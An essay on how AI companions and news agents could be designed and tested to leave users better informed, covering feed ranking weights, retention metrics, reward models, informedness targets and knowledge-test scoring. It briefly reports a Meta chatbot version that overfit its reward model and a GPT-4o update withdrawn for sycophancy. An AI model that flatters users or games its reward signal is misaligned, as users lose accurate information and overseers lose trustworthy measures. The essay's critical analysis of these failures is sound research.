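# Designing AI companions and news agents to inform people rather than retain them

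## What products optimise now, and where an objective sits

A recommender system is software that picks and orders what each user sees, such as the posts in a social feed, the next video or the products on a shop's front page. It chooses largely by predicting what each person will click, like, share or buy (Stray and Hadfield, 2023, *Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement*). Chatbots write their output instead of picking it from a stock, but their developers also tune them in part to how users react.

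Two newer products combine these techniques. An AI companion, such as Replika or Character.ai, is a chatbot built for a continuing personal relationship rather than a single task. A news agent is an AI system that selects, summarises and delivers news on a user's behalf. A company could in principle design any of these products to keep people well informed. How hard that would be depends on what the products are optimised for now and where inside a company an objective takes effect.

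### How a feed orders posts

X, formerly Twitter, has published much of the code behind its main feed. According to *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026), the 2025 version first gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers. Machine-learning models then estimate how the user would react to each one. Filters remove posts that are too old, already seen or unsafe, and a final step mixes the rest with advertisements.

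The order comes from a ranking formula, a weighted sum that Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, write as S = Σ wₖpₖ, where pₖ is the predicted probability that the user takes action k (such as a like or a reply) and wₖ is the weight on that action. They point out that the probabilities are forecasts, while the weights are the platform's judgement of what each reaction is worth. Data can show that a forecast is wrong, but it can determine a weight only after someone has decided what the weights are for.

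An invented example shows how that judgement can change a ranking. Suppose the models predict that post A has a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, while post B has a 5% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a reply. Under the weights X published in 2023, 0.5 for a like and 13.5 for a reply, A scores 0.235 and B scores 0.295, so B ranks first. With the reply weight of 5.0 that X published in August 2026, A scores 0.15 and B scores 0.125, so A ranks first even though the predictions are the same.

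*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the August code, counts about sixty such terms in the real formula, some of them negative. It also explains that the weights multiply the chance that this viewer will act, not the number of people who already have, and that the chance of a report is usually tiny. Many people had wrongly concluded from a report's weight of −234 that one report cancels 468 likes.

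### Engagement and retention

Engagement is what a user does with a particular item or message, such as clicking, liking, replying or watching. Retention applies to the user rather than to any one item, and is whether they choose to come back. Companies usually count it as daily or monthly active users or as sessions. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), written after a day-long workshop that included staff from seven large platforms, makes the same distinction.

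Short-term engagement and retention can move in opposite directions. When YouTube began optimising for watch time as well as clicks in 2012, clicks fell at first and retention later rose. Companies therefore track the two separately. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026), Pinterest reports saves and downloads as one outcome and daily, weekly and monthly active users as another.

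Companies usually use A/B tests for both, randomly assigning users to the current version or a changed one and comparing what the two groups do. The effects on retention can be very small. The test of a new search model in *SERM* (2026) found a gain of 0.0359% in the share of users returning within 14 days, or about 36 people in every 100,000. A company needs a very large user base to detect a difference that small, and it cannot wait two weeks to learn how each post affects retention. So it ranks posts by predicted engagement, which is available immediately, and hopes that retention follows.

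### How a chatbot acquires its aim

A chatbot writes responses rather than sorting a list, and its objective enters during training. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), developers take a model already trained on a large body of text, train it further on examples of ideal responses, and then apply reinforcement learning. In that last stage, the model writes responses to a prompt, a reward signal scores them, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. OpenAI combines several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. Their relative weights shape the model much as the weights in a ranking formula shape a feed. The company then runs a small A/B test and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

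For the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, engagement is the stated goal. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta pursued it. A training algorithm cannot use a week of user behaviour directly to work out how to adjust the model, so the team built substitutes. Annotators compared pairs of replies and marked the more engaging one. The team then trained a preference model on these comparisons to give each reply a score r, such that the probability of reply A beating reply B is σ(r_A − r_B), where σ is a curve that turns any number into a probability. This score served as the main reward. The team also had models that predicted users' behaviour. To help choose which replies to train on, it used the two that predicted whether the user would write again within ten minutes and whether they would give a thumbs-up.

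Each new version then went through a seven-day A/B test with two measures. "Breadth" was the average share of periods in the week in which a user engaged at all, which is close to retention despite its name. "Depth" was the amount of engagement among those who engaged. Neither measure covered what a user knew at the end of the week. Seven of the eight versions Meta deployed after the public launch in July 2024 improved on the baseline, the best of them by 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

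### Four places to put an objective

Someone who says that a platform "maximises engagement" may mean any of four things, which Cunningham and colleagues separate as follows.

| Level | What it decides | Time span | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company goal | What counts as success for the company or a whole team | Continuing | Daily users, revenue, share of views that break policy |
| Team goal | How much a team's changes achieved, against a holdout group of users who never received them | 6 to 12 months | Difference in daily users, impressions, quality |
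| Launch test | Whether one change goes out to everyone | 1 to 2 weeks | Difference in clicks, impressions, quality |
| Weight in the ranking formula | The order of items on a screen | Each time the feed loads | Predicted click, predicted quality |

A team at a feed company that wants its users to end up better informed might start with the ranking formula. Changing the weights on the existing predictions would probably not be enough. Li and Gao rebuilt X's ranking in a simulation and held back posts unlikely to draw replies or quotes. Posts with misleading claims fell no further than others, because predictions of engagement carry little information about whether a claim is true. The team would therefore need a new prediction. It could ask a random sample of users whether a given post was informative, train a model to predict the answer, and add that prediction to the formula at a low, a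 medium and a high weight.

The company runs the three variants in a two-week launch test. At the high weight, users rate 6% more of the posts they see as informative, but daily users fall by 0.3%. At the medium weight, the figures are 3% and 0.1%. At the low weight, users rate 1% more posts as informative, with no measurable loss of daily users. The company's launch rule forbids any drop in daily users, so it ships the low weight and can truthfully say that its feed ranks posts by how informative they are.

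A month later another team proposes a video carousel that raises daily users by 0.2% and pushes the informative posts further down the screen. The launch test doesn't measure informativeness, so the carousel ships too. At the end of the half-year each team compares its work with a holdout group. The goal is daily users, so only the carousel team has a gain to report. The company's own goal is daily users and revenue, so it assigns next year's engineers to the carousel. The formula still contains its term for informing people, but every decision about which formula to keep favours return visits.

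The upper levels tend to prevail because weights are so easy to revise. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, by Mick, an X user who reads each code release, lists five successive values for the "not interested" weight between August and early December 2026, from −43.2 to −55.72. If a company decides whether to launch each such revision by its effect on return visits, it has many chances to shrink any term that reduces them. A company might get further by changing the launch test. It could leave the engagement predictions alone and refuse to launch anything that lowered users' scores on a test of knowledge.

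The levels can also conflict when everyone involved cares only about use. Facebook kept a group of users on a feed with fewer quality terms, such as those against clickbait. Cunningham and colleagues report that these users saw about 0.4% more posts than others after a month, but were less active after two years. In a launch test of one or two weeks, dropping the terms would have looked like an improvement.

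### Retention as a measure of value

Selecting on return visits has several advantages. People mostly go back to what serves them, and they decide whether to return after experiencing the last visit, whereas they click on a headline before reading the article. Server logs record return visits for every user, so no survey is needed. The measure is also hard to fake, because an author can write to attract replies but can't do much to affect whether a stranger opens the app the following week. Many people at the workshop also believed that showing better content raises retention in the long run. If so, the commercial aim already achieves some of what critics want from a different one.

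Ranking by predicted engagement seems to keep people using a service. Twitter left some users on a chronological feed for years, and they saw about 38% fewer posts a day than other users. Platforms at the workshop also reported lower retention in such groups. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of predicted engagement, because the ranked feeds also included quality measures and much else.

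The measure's weakness is that it counts return visits without recording why people came back. They may return out of habit, because the product flatters them, because a story broke off before the end, or because a companion app answered their goodbye with a hook. These visits count the same as a return by someone who got a clear and correct answer last time. A clear answer may even lead to fewer visits, since someone who has found out when their tax return is due doesn't need to ask again the next day.

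Retention metrics capture only the failures that users notice, and this further difficulty seems to me the decisive one for informing people. Users leave a slow app or a dull feed, but a false belief feels just like a true one to the person who holds it, so someone who has picked one up will return as contentedly as someone who has not.

Engagement, the stand-in for retention, has its own problems. 404 Media reported on a study in which researchers asked X users about their values and compared the answers with the posts they saw. The posts available from accounts that users followed reflected their stated values, but the posts the algorithm was more likely to amplify tended to conflict with them.

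### Why a proxy degrades under pressure

A proxy signal is an easily measured substitute for the result actually wanted. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that such a measure loses its value once people use it as a target. A simple model helps explain why. Let a post's predicted replies be P = V + E, where V is how informative the post is and E is everything else that makes people reply, including anger. Suppose V and E are independent and follow bell curves with equal variance. Then a post two units above average on P is, on average, one unit above average on V. At this point, ranking by replies still favours informative posts, though half of what it selects for is anger and other causes of replies.

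Authors then notice which posts rise. They can raise E with a provocative question, while raising V takes research, so most of their new effort goes into E. Predicted replies keep climbing on the company's charts, but the top posts become no more informative, and perhaps less so as provocative posts crowd out the rest. X has had to respond. Mick found that its code now labels posts that fish for replies. According to X, predicted replies no longer count for those posts, but Mick could not confirm that this change was switched on.

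The same thing can happen with a chatbot without any outside author, because training selects for whatever scores well. It happened with the twelfth version of Meta's chatbot. On prompts from real users, the preference model scored its replies above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, whereas successful versions had stayed between 50% and 65%. On internal prompts the figure was 43.7%. In the live test, depth of engagement fell by 2.9% and breadth hardly changed. Nie and colleagues concluded that the model had overfitted to its reward, and they set a ceiling of 65% for later versions. Meta caught the failure because its real target was engagement, which it could measure within a week. If the target had been what users knew, Meta would have had to test their knowledge to find the failure.

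### Attachment and selection

The argument for optimising retention is weaker for AI companions because users can become attached to them. Someone fond of a companion may open it every evening whether or not it was right about their lease or their medication. Contradicting users may also weaken that attachment, so a reward signal that reflects what they like can favour agreement over accuracy. OpenAI met this tendency even in a general assistant, and in April 2025 it withdrew a GPT-4o update for sycophancy, meaning that the update flattered users and agreed with them at the expense of accuracy.

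With a news agent, the problem arises from selection. Someone scrolling a feed glimpses the posts they skip, and skipping is a signal. Someone who asks an agent for the morning's news may get six items out of several thousand and see no trace of the rest. Readers cannot click on, scroll past or complain about a story that never appeared, so the engagement data contain nothing about the agent's omissions. Return visits do not reveal them either, because a reader who never heard that the council had voted to raise water charges will open tomorrow's briefing as readily as one who did.

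## Deciding what counts as being informed

A team that wants a better target than return visits has to decide what its users should gain. This goal can be called informedness, meaning how accurate, well calibrated and usable people's beliefs are on matters that affect their lives or their part in public life. A product may improve one of these qualities without improving the others.

An invented example makes the possible targets easier to compare. Ruth's town is about to vote on Measure W, which would let it borrow $30 million to replace old water pipes. The measure would add $120 a year to the average property tax bill. Ruth asks a news agent about it, and the agent correctly tells her what the measure would pay for, what it would cost her and when to vote. She comes away 95% sure she should vote yes. She has not heard that opponents want the town to apply first for a state grant, which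 could cover half the cost but is not open to towns that have already borrowed.

### Five possible targets

Perhaps the most familiar target is knowledge of recent public events. In *Is Journalistic Truth Dead?*, Angelucci and Prat (2024) had a panel of journalists pick each month's three most important stories about US federal politics from the Reuters news service. They mixed these with three false stories and paid people for identifying the true ones, in 11 monthly surveys with 15,000 participants. A product with this target would get credit for keeping people up with the news, but not for telling a tenant that her protection from eviction runs out on Friday. Ruth's score would not change either, because no national panel would choose Measure W, though she would do well on a local version of the quiz.

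Discernment is the ability to tell true statements from false ones. *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work* (Guay, Berinsky and colleagues, 2023) calculates it as average belief in true items minus average belief in false ones. The measure includes true items because a product could otherwise score well by making people doubt everything. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) pooled 67 articles with 194,438 participants and found that people can tell true news from false but already lean towards doubt, as they are better at recognising false news as false than true news as true.

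The subtraction does not settle how much each kind of error matters. Suppose a user sees 95 true posts and 5 false ones, and a general warning makes them 10 percentage points less likely to believe each post. Their discernment stays the same, but on average they believe 9.5 fewer true posts and only 0.5 fewer false ones. Guay and colleagues accept that researchers may give true items more weight for this reason, as long as they state the weights before the experiment.

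A discernment test also fails to detect what someone never came across, because it supplies the statements to judge. Ruth would reject a rumour that Measure W costs $1,200 a year. She might also reject the true claim about the grant, so her result depends on whether the test includes it.

Calibration is the match between how sure people are and how often they are right. When well-calibrated people are 80% sure of something, they are right about 80% of the time. They know which of their beliefs to check before acting on them. But a person can be well calibrated and know nothing. Someone who answers "50%" to every item on a quiz where half the statements are true is perfectly calibrated, so a team would have to measure accuracy as well.

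Ruth is well calibrated about the facts the agent gave her, but an experiment in *The illusion of information adequacy* (Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher, 2024) suggests that her confidence in her vote is more doubtful. The researchers asked 1,261 Americans whether a school with a failing water supply should merge with another. A control group read three arguments for merging, three against and one neutral point. Everyone else read the neutral point and only one side's arguments. On a scale from 0 to 100, the one-sided readers averaged 71 for confidence in their recommendation and the control group 65. When some of the one-sided readers then saw the missing arguments, their confidence fell to 67. These differences are modest, and nobody can mark such a recommendation right or wrong. But people were more confident when half the arguments were missing, so their confidence is a poor guide to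 whether they have heard enough.

People show understanding by using facts, such as by explaining how something works or applying it to a new case. They often overrate how much they understand. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* gives the example of someone who believes they know how a toilet works until they try to explain it, and warns that easier access to outside information will make such illusions more common. Asking users for explanations would expose these illusions, but it would also favour articulate people and could overlook plain facts. A retired engineer may be able to explain why water pipes fail but not know that the vote is on Tuesday. Ruth could explain how the borrowing works, but not why a neighbour might vote no.

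A person is ready to decide if learning more wouldn't change their choice. Burnett, Garrett and McCubbins use a similar standard for voters in *The Dilemma of Direct Democracy*, counting a vote as competent if the voter would have cast the same one with all available knowledge of the policy's consequences. Under this standard, people don't need to learn facts that wouldn't affect their choice. However, a voter could meet it by luck, if a coin toss landed on the choice they would have made after a month's reading, or by party loyalty, if no amount of reading would change their vote. An agent scored this way could even improve its results by making its users less willing to change their minds.

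*Informed choice about breast cancer prevention* counted a woman's decision about a preventive drug as informed only if she knew enough about the drug and her intention matched her attitude towards it. By that standard, 53% of the women who received an online decision aid made an informed decision, compared with 6% of a control group, most of whom did not know enough.

Ruth's readiness depends on whether hearing about the grant would change her vote. In Gehlbach and colleagues' study, about a third of the participants who read one side and then the other changed their recommendation. If Ruth would have changed her vote, the agent failed her even though everything it told her was correct, and a quiz on the measure's basic facts would not reveal the failure. For an agent that helps people make decisions, readiness to decide combined with a minimum of knowledge therefore looks like the best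 of the five targets. A general feed usually lacks information about what its users are about to decide, so knowledge of events and discernment may be more practical targets there.

### Four things easily taken for informedness

Whichever target a team picks, it will be tempted to measure something related that is easier to improve, most obviously exposure to good sources. *Impact of a web‐based breast cancer surgery decision aid on knowledge* (Schumacher, Hanlon and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in ten US clinics, which switched at randomly assigned times from usual care to emailing new patients a link to a guide about their surgical options. Only 44% of the patients in the guide group looked at it. The guide group averaged 69.6% on a later knowledge test and the usual-care group 66.1%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

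The guide group nevertheless felt better informed, rating themselves 5.6 out of 10 on average, compared with 4.8. Patients gave this rating before they met the surgeon and took the test afterwards, so the surgeons may have reduced a real difference in knowledge before it could be measured. That timing less easily explains why patients without a college degree scored about six percentage points lower on the test but felt no less informed than the others. A company that asked users only how informed they felt would overlook the people it was serving worst.

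People often feel better informed as their knowledge improves. *Providing information about options in patient decision aids* cites a review that combined 16 studies and found that such aids lowered patients' sense of being uninformed by 7 points out of 100, and Schumacher and colleagues note that most earlier studies of breast cancer aids found gains in knowledge. But this feeling does not reliably reflect what people are missing. In Gehlbach and colleagues' study, readers given only one side, and so half the arguments, rated their information as no less adequate than the control group did. In *IDEA*, Heitz, Mattis and colleagues sensibly kept such measures separate. In a two-week study of a British news app, they logged what people read and surveyed them on what they recalled, how much they thought they knew and how satisfied they were.

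Truthful output is necessary, but Ruth's case shows that it is not enough. Downs (1957), in *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy*, explained how persuaders can sway uncertain voters without saying anything false, by giving them only the facts that favour one side. In the school experiment, readers of the arguments for merging recommended it 33 percentage points more often than the control group, and readers of the arguments against it 32 points less often. A company that checked each of its agent's sentences for accuracy could miss an effect that large.

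A companion can also persuade someone of something true without informing them. If it wins its user over to vaccination through flattery or repetition, the user holds a correct belief but could not defend it, and the same methods would have worked for a false one. The drug trial did not count any particular decision as success, whereas a team measuring persuasion would have had to treat either the women who decided against the drug or those who chose it as failures. Of the informed decisions in the decision-aid group, 89% were against taking the drug.

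### Whether knowing more is worth the effort

Downs is better known for an argument that would make the whole project look misguided. Even free information takes time to acquire, so a rational person acquires it only while the expected benefit outweighs the time spent. For a voter, the expected benefit is p × B, where p is the chance that their vote decides the result and B is what the right result is worth to them. Suppose the right result on Measure W is worth $1,000 to Ruth and her vote has a 1 in 10,000 chance of deciding it. Working out how to vote is then worth ten cents to her, which doesn't justify spending an hour on the town budget. Downs concluded that political ignorance is a rational response to life in a large democracy rather than a sign of apathy.

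The calculation changes if Ruth cares about other people. If the right result is worth $1,000 to each of the town's 10,000 households and she values their gains as much as her own, the same tiny chance is worth $1,000 to her. Downs himself noted that a rational person might still become well informed because they enjoy it, expect a very close election, or want to influence other voters or the government. His argument also has little force for private decisions, such as a patient's choice between operations, because the person choosing bears the result.

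Downs set aside the information people pick up without trying, for example from the radio on the way to work. A feed supplies a good deal of this information. If a company makes the twenty minutes someone already spends scrolling more informative, that person spends no extra time. His argument is therefore a good reason to limit how much time a product takes up, but not to give up on informing people.

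A related objection is that citizens need to know far less than reformers assume. Schudson (1998), in *Changing Concepts of Democracy*, used California's 1996 voter guide as an example of the ideal of the informed citizen taken to absurdity. He proposed a "monitorial" citizen instead, who scans the news the way parents watch small children at a pool, looking idle but ready to act. When such citizens vote, they can use cues, such as which groups support a measure. Lupia (1994), in *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, surveyed Californians who faced five complicated ballot measures on insurance, and found that badly informed voters with the right cues could vote much like relatively well-informed ones. Kang (2003), in *Democratizing Direct Democracy*, blamed voters' confusion over ballot measures on a shortage of cues rather than ignorance.

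*When Ignorance Isn't Bliss*, however, argues that cues cannot make up for widespread ignorance and sometimes make its effects worse. Burnett and colleagues tested the value of cues with a 2008 exit poll of 1,002 San Diego voters. The poll covered Proposition 7, which would have required California's utilities to generate half their power from renewable sources by 2025. About 26% of respondents voted against their own stated view on paying more for renewable energy. Voters who knew that the electricity companies opposed the measure matched their votes to their views no better than others did, but the same was true of voters who knew basic facts about the measure.

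This result is a problem both for people who want to teach voters facts and for people who rely on cues. Burnett and colleagues acknowledge that a voter who favoured renewable energy might have rejected Proposition 7 as a bad way to get it, and that the poll would have counted that vote as a mistake. The poll also asked only three questions about the measure, and only 2.4% of voters got all three right, so it cannot show how thorough knowledge would have affected their votes.

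Schudson's picture seems right about most issues on most days. But monitoring works only if people hear about trouble, and someone who uses a news agent relies on it to do much of the monitoring. For most subjects, a team could therefore set a modest target: users hear about developments they would want to act on and know who stands on which side. It could keep the demanding target for the few decisions a user is about to make. Even a cue would have helped Ruth, because if the agent had mentioned that a taxpayers' group opposed Measure W, she would at least have known there was another side.

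### Who chooses the facts

The people who write a test of knowledge have power over its results. Angelucci and Prat illustrate this with an earlier survey by Price and Zaller, in which 14% of participants remembered a congressional debate on health insurance and 65% remembered a trip to Europe by President Bush. A researcher could make the public look ignorant or well informed by choosing between the two. A company has more at stake than a researcher, because it will also adjust its product to the test. Angelucci and Prat do not claim that their own selection is objective, but they say who made it and how, so that others can object.

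Letting users set their own goals avoids much of the problem. Ruth could tell the agent that she wants to understand everything on her ballot and nothing about foreign affairs. But people cannot ask for things they don't know exist. Gehlbach and colleagues compare their readers to a driver who honks at a stopped car because he can't see the mother crossing in front of it with a stroller. User-set goals would therefore suit a companion helping with a lease better than an agent covering a town council.

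An editorial mandate gives the choice to named editors who publish their criteria and answer for them. They can include topics no user would have thought to request, but one group's view of what is important then shapes what everybody learns. In a pluralist question set, supporters and opponents of a measure each propose questions, and the team keeps those whose answers both accept, along with each side's best argument. But either side can veto an inconvenient fact, so someone neutral has to settle disputes. For a ballot measure, the pluralist set seems to me the fairest of the three arrangements, because the sides are easy to identify and each has a reason to catch the other's omissions.

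None of this addresses people who don't want to know more. A patient may prefer not to hear survival statistics, and someone who opens an app after a night shift to look at dogs did not ask to learn about politics. Angelucci raised a similar doubt in an interview with the American Economic Association. He said that people who agree on the facts still draw different conclusions from them, and he wondered whether anyone should even try to change how they reason.

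Feeds already steer people, but that hardly justifies steering them somewhere else. A better defence of the project is that a product can supply material and leave the judgement to the user. Abayomi Baiyere and colleagues tested this approach by giving people evidence relevant to a news claim instead of a verdict on it, according to the Smith School of Business in *Can this new way to fight misinformation work?* In Ruth's case, the agent could add one sentence about the grant and offer more. If she tells it to stop, it should stop. The team should count such refusals, because otherwise it could raise its average score by encouraging its least informed users to opt out.

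### Writing the target down

A usable specification has to say whose knowledge should improve, since an average can rise while the gap between groups widens. Angelucci and Prat estimated that older, college-educated White men with high incomes were 18 percentage points more likely to pick out a true story than people with the opposite characteristics. Whether a story favoured someone's party made a difference of only about 2 points. The specification also has to say when knowledge will be measured, because in the same surveys people's chance of picking out the true story fell by 2 to 3 points with each month after the event.

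The team should fix the pass mark before it sees any results. *A Community Jury on initiating weight management conversations in primary care* did this, requiring jurors to get half the comprehension questions right. A specification for Ruth's agent, with invented figures, might read as follows:

> On the day of the vote, at least 70% of the registered voters who asked the agent about a local measure can say what the measure would do, what it would cost them, who supports and opposes it, and the main argument on each side. At least 70% of those without a college degree can do the same. No more than one voter in ten changes their choice after reading the strongest case against it. Both campaigns propose the questions, and a town librarian settles disputes. The typical voter spends no more than ten minutes with the agent on each measure. Anyone may decline the extra information, and the team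 reports how many do.

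## Testing whether people are better informed

Ruth's agent has a target for what voters know on the day of the vote, which a company can measure only by asking them. It can run an A/B test, as it would for engagement, but give both groups the same knowledge test some weeks later and compare their average scores. Random assignment is essential, because people who choose to switch on a news agent probably already follow the news more closely.

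Most of the difficulty is in the test itself. Three existing tests are good starting points, though each would miss much of what a product might teach.

### Three existing tests

Delli Carpini and Keeter (1993), in *Measuring Political Knowledge*, looked for the fewest questions that would show how much an American knows about national politics. They put 42 factual questions to 610 people by telephone, analysed answers from 449 others in a long-running academic election survey, and recommended five questions. Interviewers ask what office the vice president, identified only by name, holds, who decides whether a law is constitutional, what majority Congress needs to override a veto, which party has the most seats in the House, and which party is more conservative. In the election survey, 84% of people knew the vice president's office and 37% knew the veto rule. Researchers often use these five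 questions, as Barabas, Jerit and colleagues (2014) note.

Even a short test of this kind can predict how many facts a person will use in a political discussion. Delli Carpini and Keeter invited 21 people who had answered four such questions to two-hour group discussions and counted the facts each person used. The test score predicted the count better than education or interest in politics did, with a correlation of 0.51.

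But the battery is poorly suited to judging a product. The veto rule stays the same from year to year, and few people will learn it from a month of scrolling. PoliSciData, summarising research on more than 300 knowledge questions, reports that media exposure helps people more with topical facts than with general or unchanging ones. Delli Carpini and Keeter also found that knowledge of state and local politics is distinct from knowledge of national politics, so Ruth's score would be a poor measure of how well she understands Measure W.

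Angelucci and Prat's monthly quiz tests knowledge of recent events. Each week their journalists picked the five most important of about 80 Reuters stories, and at the end of the month they ranked the stories they had picked. They wrote up the top three as short statements, mostly in the past tense and without figures. The quiz also includes false statements, some of them from the fact-checking site Snopes. The journalists invented the rest, matching the true statements in length and style and avoiding denials of real events. The Journalist's Resource gives as examples a real headline about Zelenskyy pleading with Congress and an invented one about Biden making climate lessons compulsory up to eighth grade.

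Participants had to pick exactly three of the six statements. On average they picked a true statement 75% of the time and a false one 25% of the time, but the rule meant that these two figures had to add up to 100%. Someone who believes everything and someone who doubts everything must both pick three, so their answers don't reveal this difference. Participants also did not say how sure they were, so Angelucci and Prat used a statistical model to estimate their confidence. They estimated that if people were shown a typical true story and a false one, 82% would choose the true story, but only 47% would be confident enough to give it odds of nine to one.

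A company could more easily copy the test in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), an experiment that used a browser extension to change what people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X around the 2024 US election. For each survey, the researchers took five top political headlines from the previous two weeks of Google News and altered two, or occasionally three, to make them false. Participants marked which were "true events that occurred in the last month" and which were "false and did not occur", or answered "unsure". The team registered this wording before changing the feeds (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, 2024, *Prosocial Ranking Challenge*), so it could not switch to a more flattering test afterwards.

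A test with five headlines gives a coarse score, and most people hear about top political stories from other sources. One of the algorithms in the experiment added news matched to each user's interests, but everyone answered questions about the same national stories. The test would therefore not have measured how much a user learned about farm policy, for example.

The false headlines also tended to reverse the outcome of a real event, as in "Google is not an illegal monopoly, federal court rules". A reader who had heard about the case but not the result could easily mark that headline as true. Angelucci and Prat's rule against denials would have excluded it. Invented headlines test whether people noticed the real story at all, but for a voter it usually matters more to know how the story ended, which reversed headlines test.

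### Writing the questions and running the test

Suppose a company offers Ruth's agent in several hundred towns and has a new version that it hopes will inform voters better. Before anyone writes test questions, the company should decide where the facts will come from. For a ballot measure, the sources could be the official text, the town's cost estimate and a statement from each campaign. The agent's own answers would be a poor source, because users of the new version would already have seen the test material. The company also needs a rule for choosing which facts to test, and the specification for Ruth's agent already includes one.

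The writers then turn half of the chosen facts into false statements by changing one detail in each. "The town could still apply for the state grant after borrowing" is a false version of a fact that Ruth needed. The false statements should match the true ones in length and tone, or people will spot them by their style. Delli Carpini and Keeter found that questions asking people to state a figure generally worked badly, so it is better to have people judge the statement "Measure W would cost the average household more than $500 a year" than to ask them for the exact sum.

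The next step is to pilot the questions. Delli Carpini and Keeter cite rules of thumb from educational testing, which are to draft one and a half to two times as many questions as the final test needs, try them on five to ten people per question, and prefer those that 30% to 70% of people get right. For a final test of 20 questions, that means drafting 30 to 40 and trying them on 150 to 400 people. Questions that almost everyone gets right leave little room for improvement. Still, a company shouldn't drop a question about the date of the vote just because most people know the answer. It can keep such questions and report their results separately.

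Users answer "true", "false" or "unsure" in three tests, one before anyone gets the new version, one shortly before the vote, and one a month or two later to see what they still remember. Repeating the same questions would partly test memory of the questionnaire, so the company can divide its questions into three sets and vary the order in which users get them, so that differences in difficulty cancel out. For a news feed, the company can use last month's stories or the civics battery in the first test to see who already follows politics, since the events in the later tests will not have happened yet.

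In *Measuring Learning in Informative Processes*, Luskin, Helfer and Sood (2016) explain why the gain between a person's two test scores can be a misleading measure of how much they learned. People who already know a subject tend to learn more about it, but most of what they learn is too advanced for the test, and someone who starts with 9 answers right out of 10 can gain only one point. Luskin and colleagues looked at two deliberative polls, events at which a sample of citizens learn about an issue and discuss it. When they used gains to explain how people's attitudes had changed, the effect of learning was statistically significant in only one of six analyses, compared with five of six when they used final scores.

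A company comparing two random groups can avoid most of this problem by comparing their final scores and using the first test only to adjust for where people started. It should not use each person's gain to decide which users its product teaches best.

The people who tune the product should never see the test questions. If they knew the test covered the grant, they could make the agent mention grants in every answer, and scores would rise without users learning more about the rest of the ballot. A separate group can write the test after the engineers have frozen the new version, report only overall scores, and retire each question after use. If the product is a chatbot, the group also has to keep the questions out of the training data.

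### Scoring the answers

Discernment is a person's average belief in the true statements minus their average belief in the false ones, where an answer of "true" counts as 1, "unsure" as 0.5 and "false" as 0. For example, if Ruth takes a test with ten true statements and ten false ones, she might mark seven of the true statements as true, one as unsure and two as false. Her average belief in them is 0.75. If she marks two of the false statements as true, one as unsure and seven as false, her average belief in those is 0.25. Her discernment is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50. Someone who marked everything true, or everything false, would score zero.

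The company should report average belief in true statements and in false ones, as well as the difference between them. A new version could raise discernment to 0.60 by increasing belief in true statements to 0.85, which would mean its users had learned more about what is going on, or by reducing belief in false statements to 0.15, which would mean they had become better at rejecting errors.

Guessing inflates the number of right answers. The standard correction is R − W/(k − 1), where R is the number right, W the number wrong and k the number of options, not counting "unsure". A blind guesser gets, on average, one answer right for every k − 1 wrong, so W/(k − 1) estimates how many right answers were lucky guesses. Ruth had 14 right and 4 wrong with two options, so her corrected score is 14 − 4 = 10 out of 20, or 0.50.

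That equals her discernment. The two measures always agree when a test has equal numbers of true and false statements and "unsure" counts as half, so a company that reports discernment this way has already corrected for blind guessing.

The correction assumes that people who answer wrongly were guessing. If a neighbour had misled Ruth about four points, she would have known the other 14, but the formula would count four of those as lucky guesses. Delli Carpini and Keeter tried to discourage guessing by telling respondents that "many people don't know the answers to these questions". Some testing specialists prefer to tell everyone to guess, because bold people otherwise guess more than cautious ones. A companion that makes its users more confident might lead them to answer more questions, and so get more right, without knowing any more.

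To measure calibration, the company needs to ask how likely each statement is to be true, from 0% to 100%. The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, is the average squared gap between these probabilities and the truth:

B = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the stated probability and oᵢ is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. A lower score is better. Suppose Ruth gives three true statements 90%, 80% and 60%, and two false ones 30% and 60%. The squared gaps are 0.01, 0.04, 0.16, 0.09 and 0.36, which average 0.132. Her neighbour is certain about all five and wrong about one of the false ones, so his score is 1/5 = 0.20. Both leaned the right way on four of the five statements, but he does worse because he was certain of his mistake. People also have no reason to exaggerate their confidence, because someone who thinks a statement is 70% likely to be true gets the best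 expected score by saying 70%.

The Brier score reflects both calibration and knowledge, so the perfectly calibrated person who answers 50% to everything still scores 0.25. To measure calibration alone, the company can group answers by stated probability. If users gave 80% to 1,000 statements and only 650 were true, they were overconfident by 15 points. Their Brier score on those statements is also 0.25, and saying 65% would have improved it to about 0.23. A single user answers too few questions for this comparison, so the company has to pool answers from many users.

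### Testing understanding

A person can pass all these tests by recognising sentences they have seen before. Asking them to explain something is a harder test. It also exposes people's overconfidence in their understanding of things like how a toilet works, which Rozenblit and Keil named the illusion of explanatory depth.

*Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes the original procedure. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale of understanding, with examples of shallow, partial and deep knowledge. They rated how well they understood 48 things, such as zippers and can openers, and then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them. Next they answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again. Ratings fell after participants tried to explain. They had overestimated their understanding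 of mechanisms more than their knowledge of film plots, facts such as capital cities, or procedures such as cooking pasta.

The same gap appears with public issues. In *Explaining public understanding of the concepts of climate change, nutrition, poverty*, an international survey, more than 70% of participants said they could explain climate change, but only about 41% chose the correct definition and explanation from three options. The gap was much smaller for healthy nutrition, where at least 63% chose correctly.

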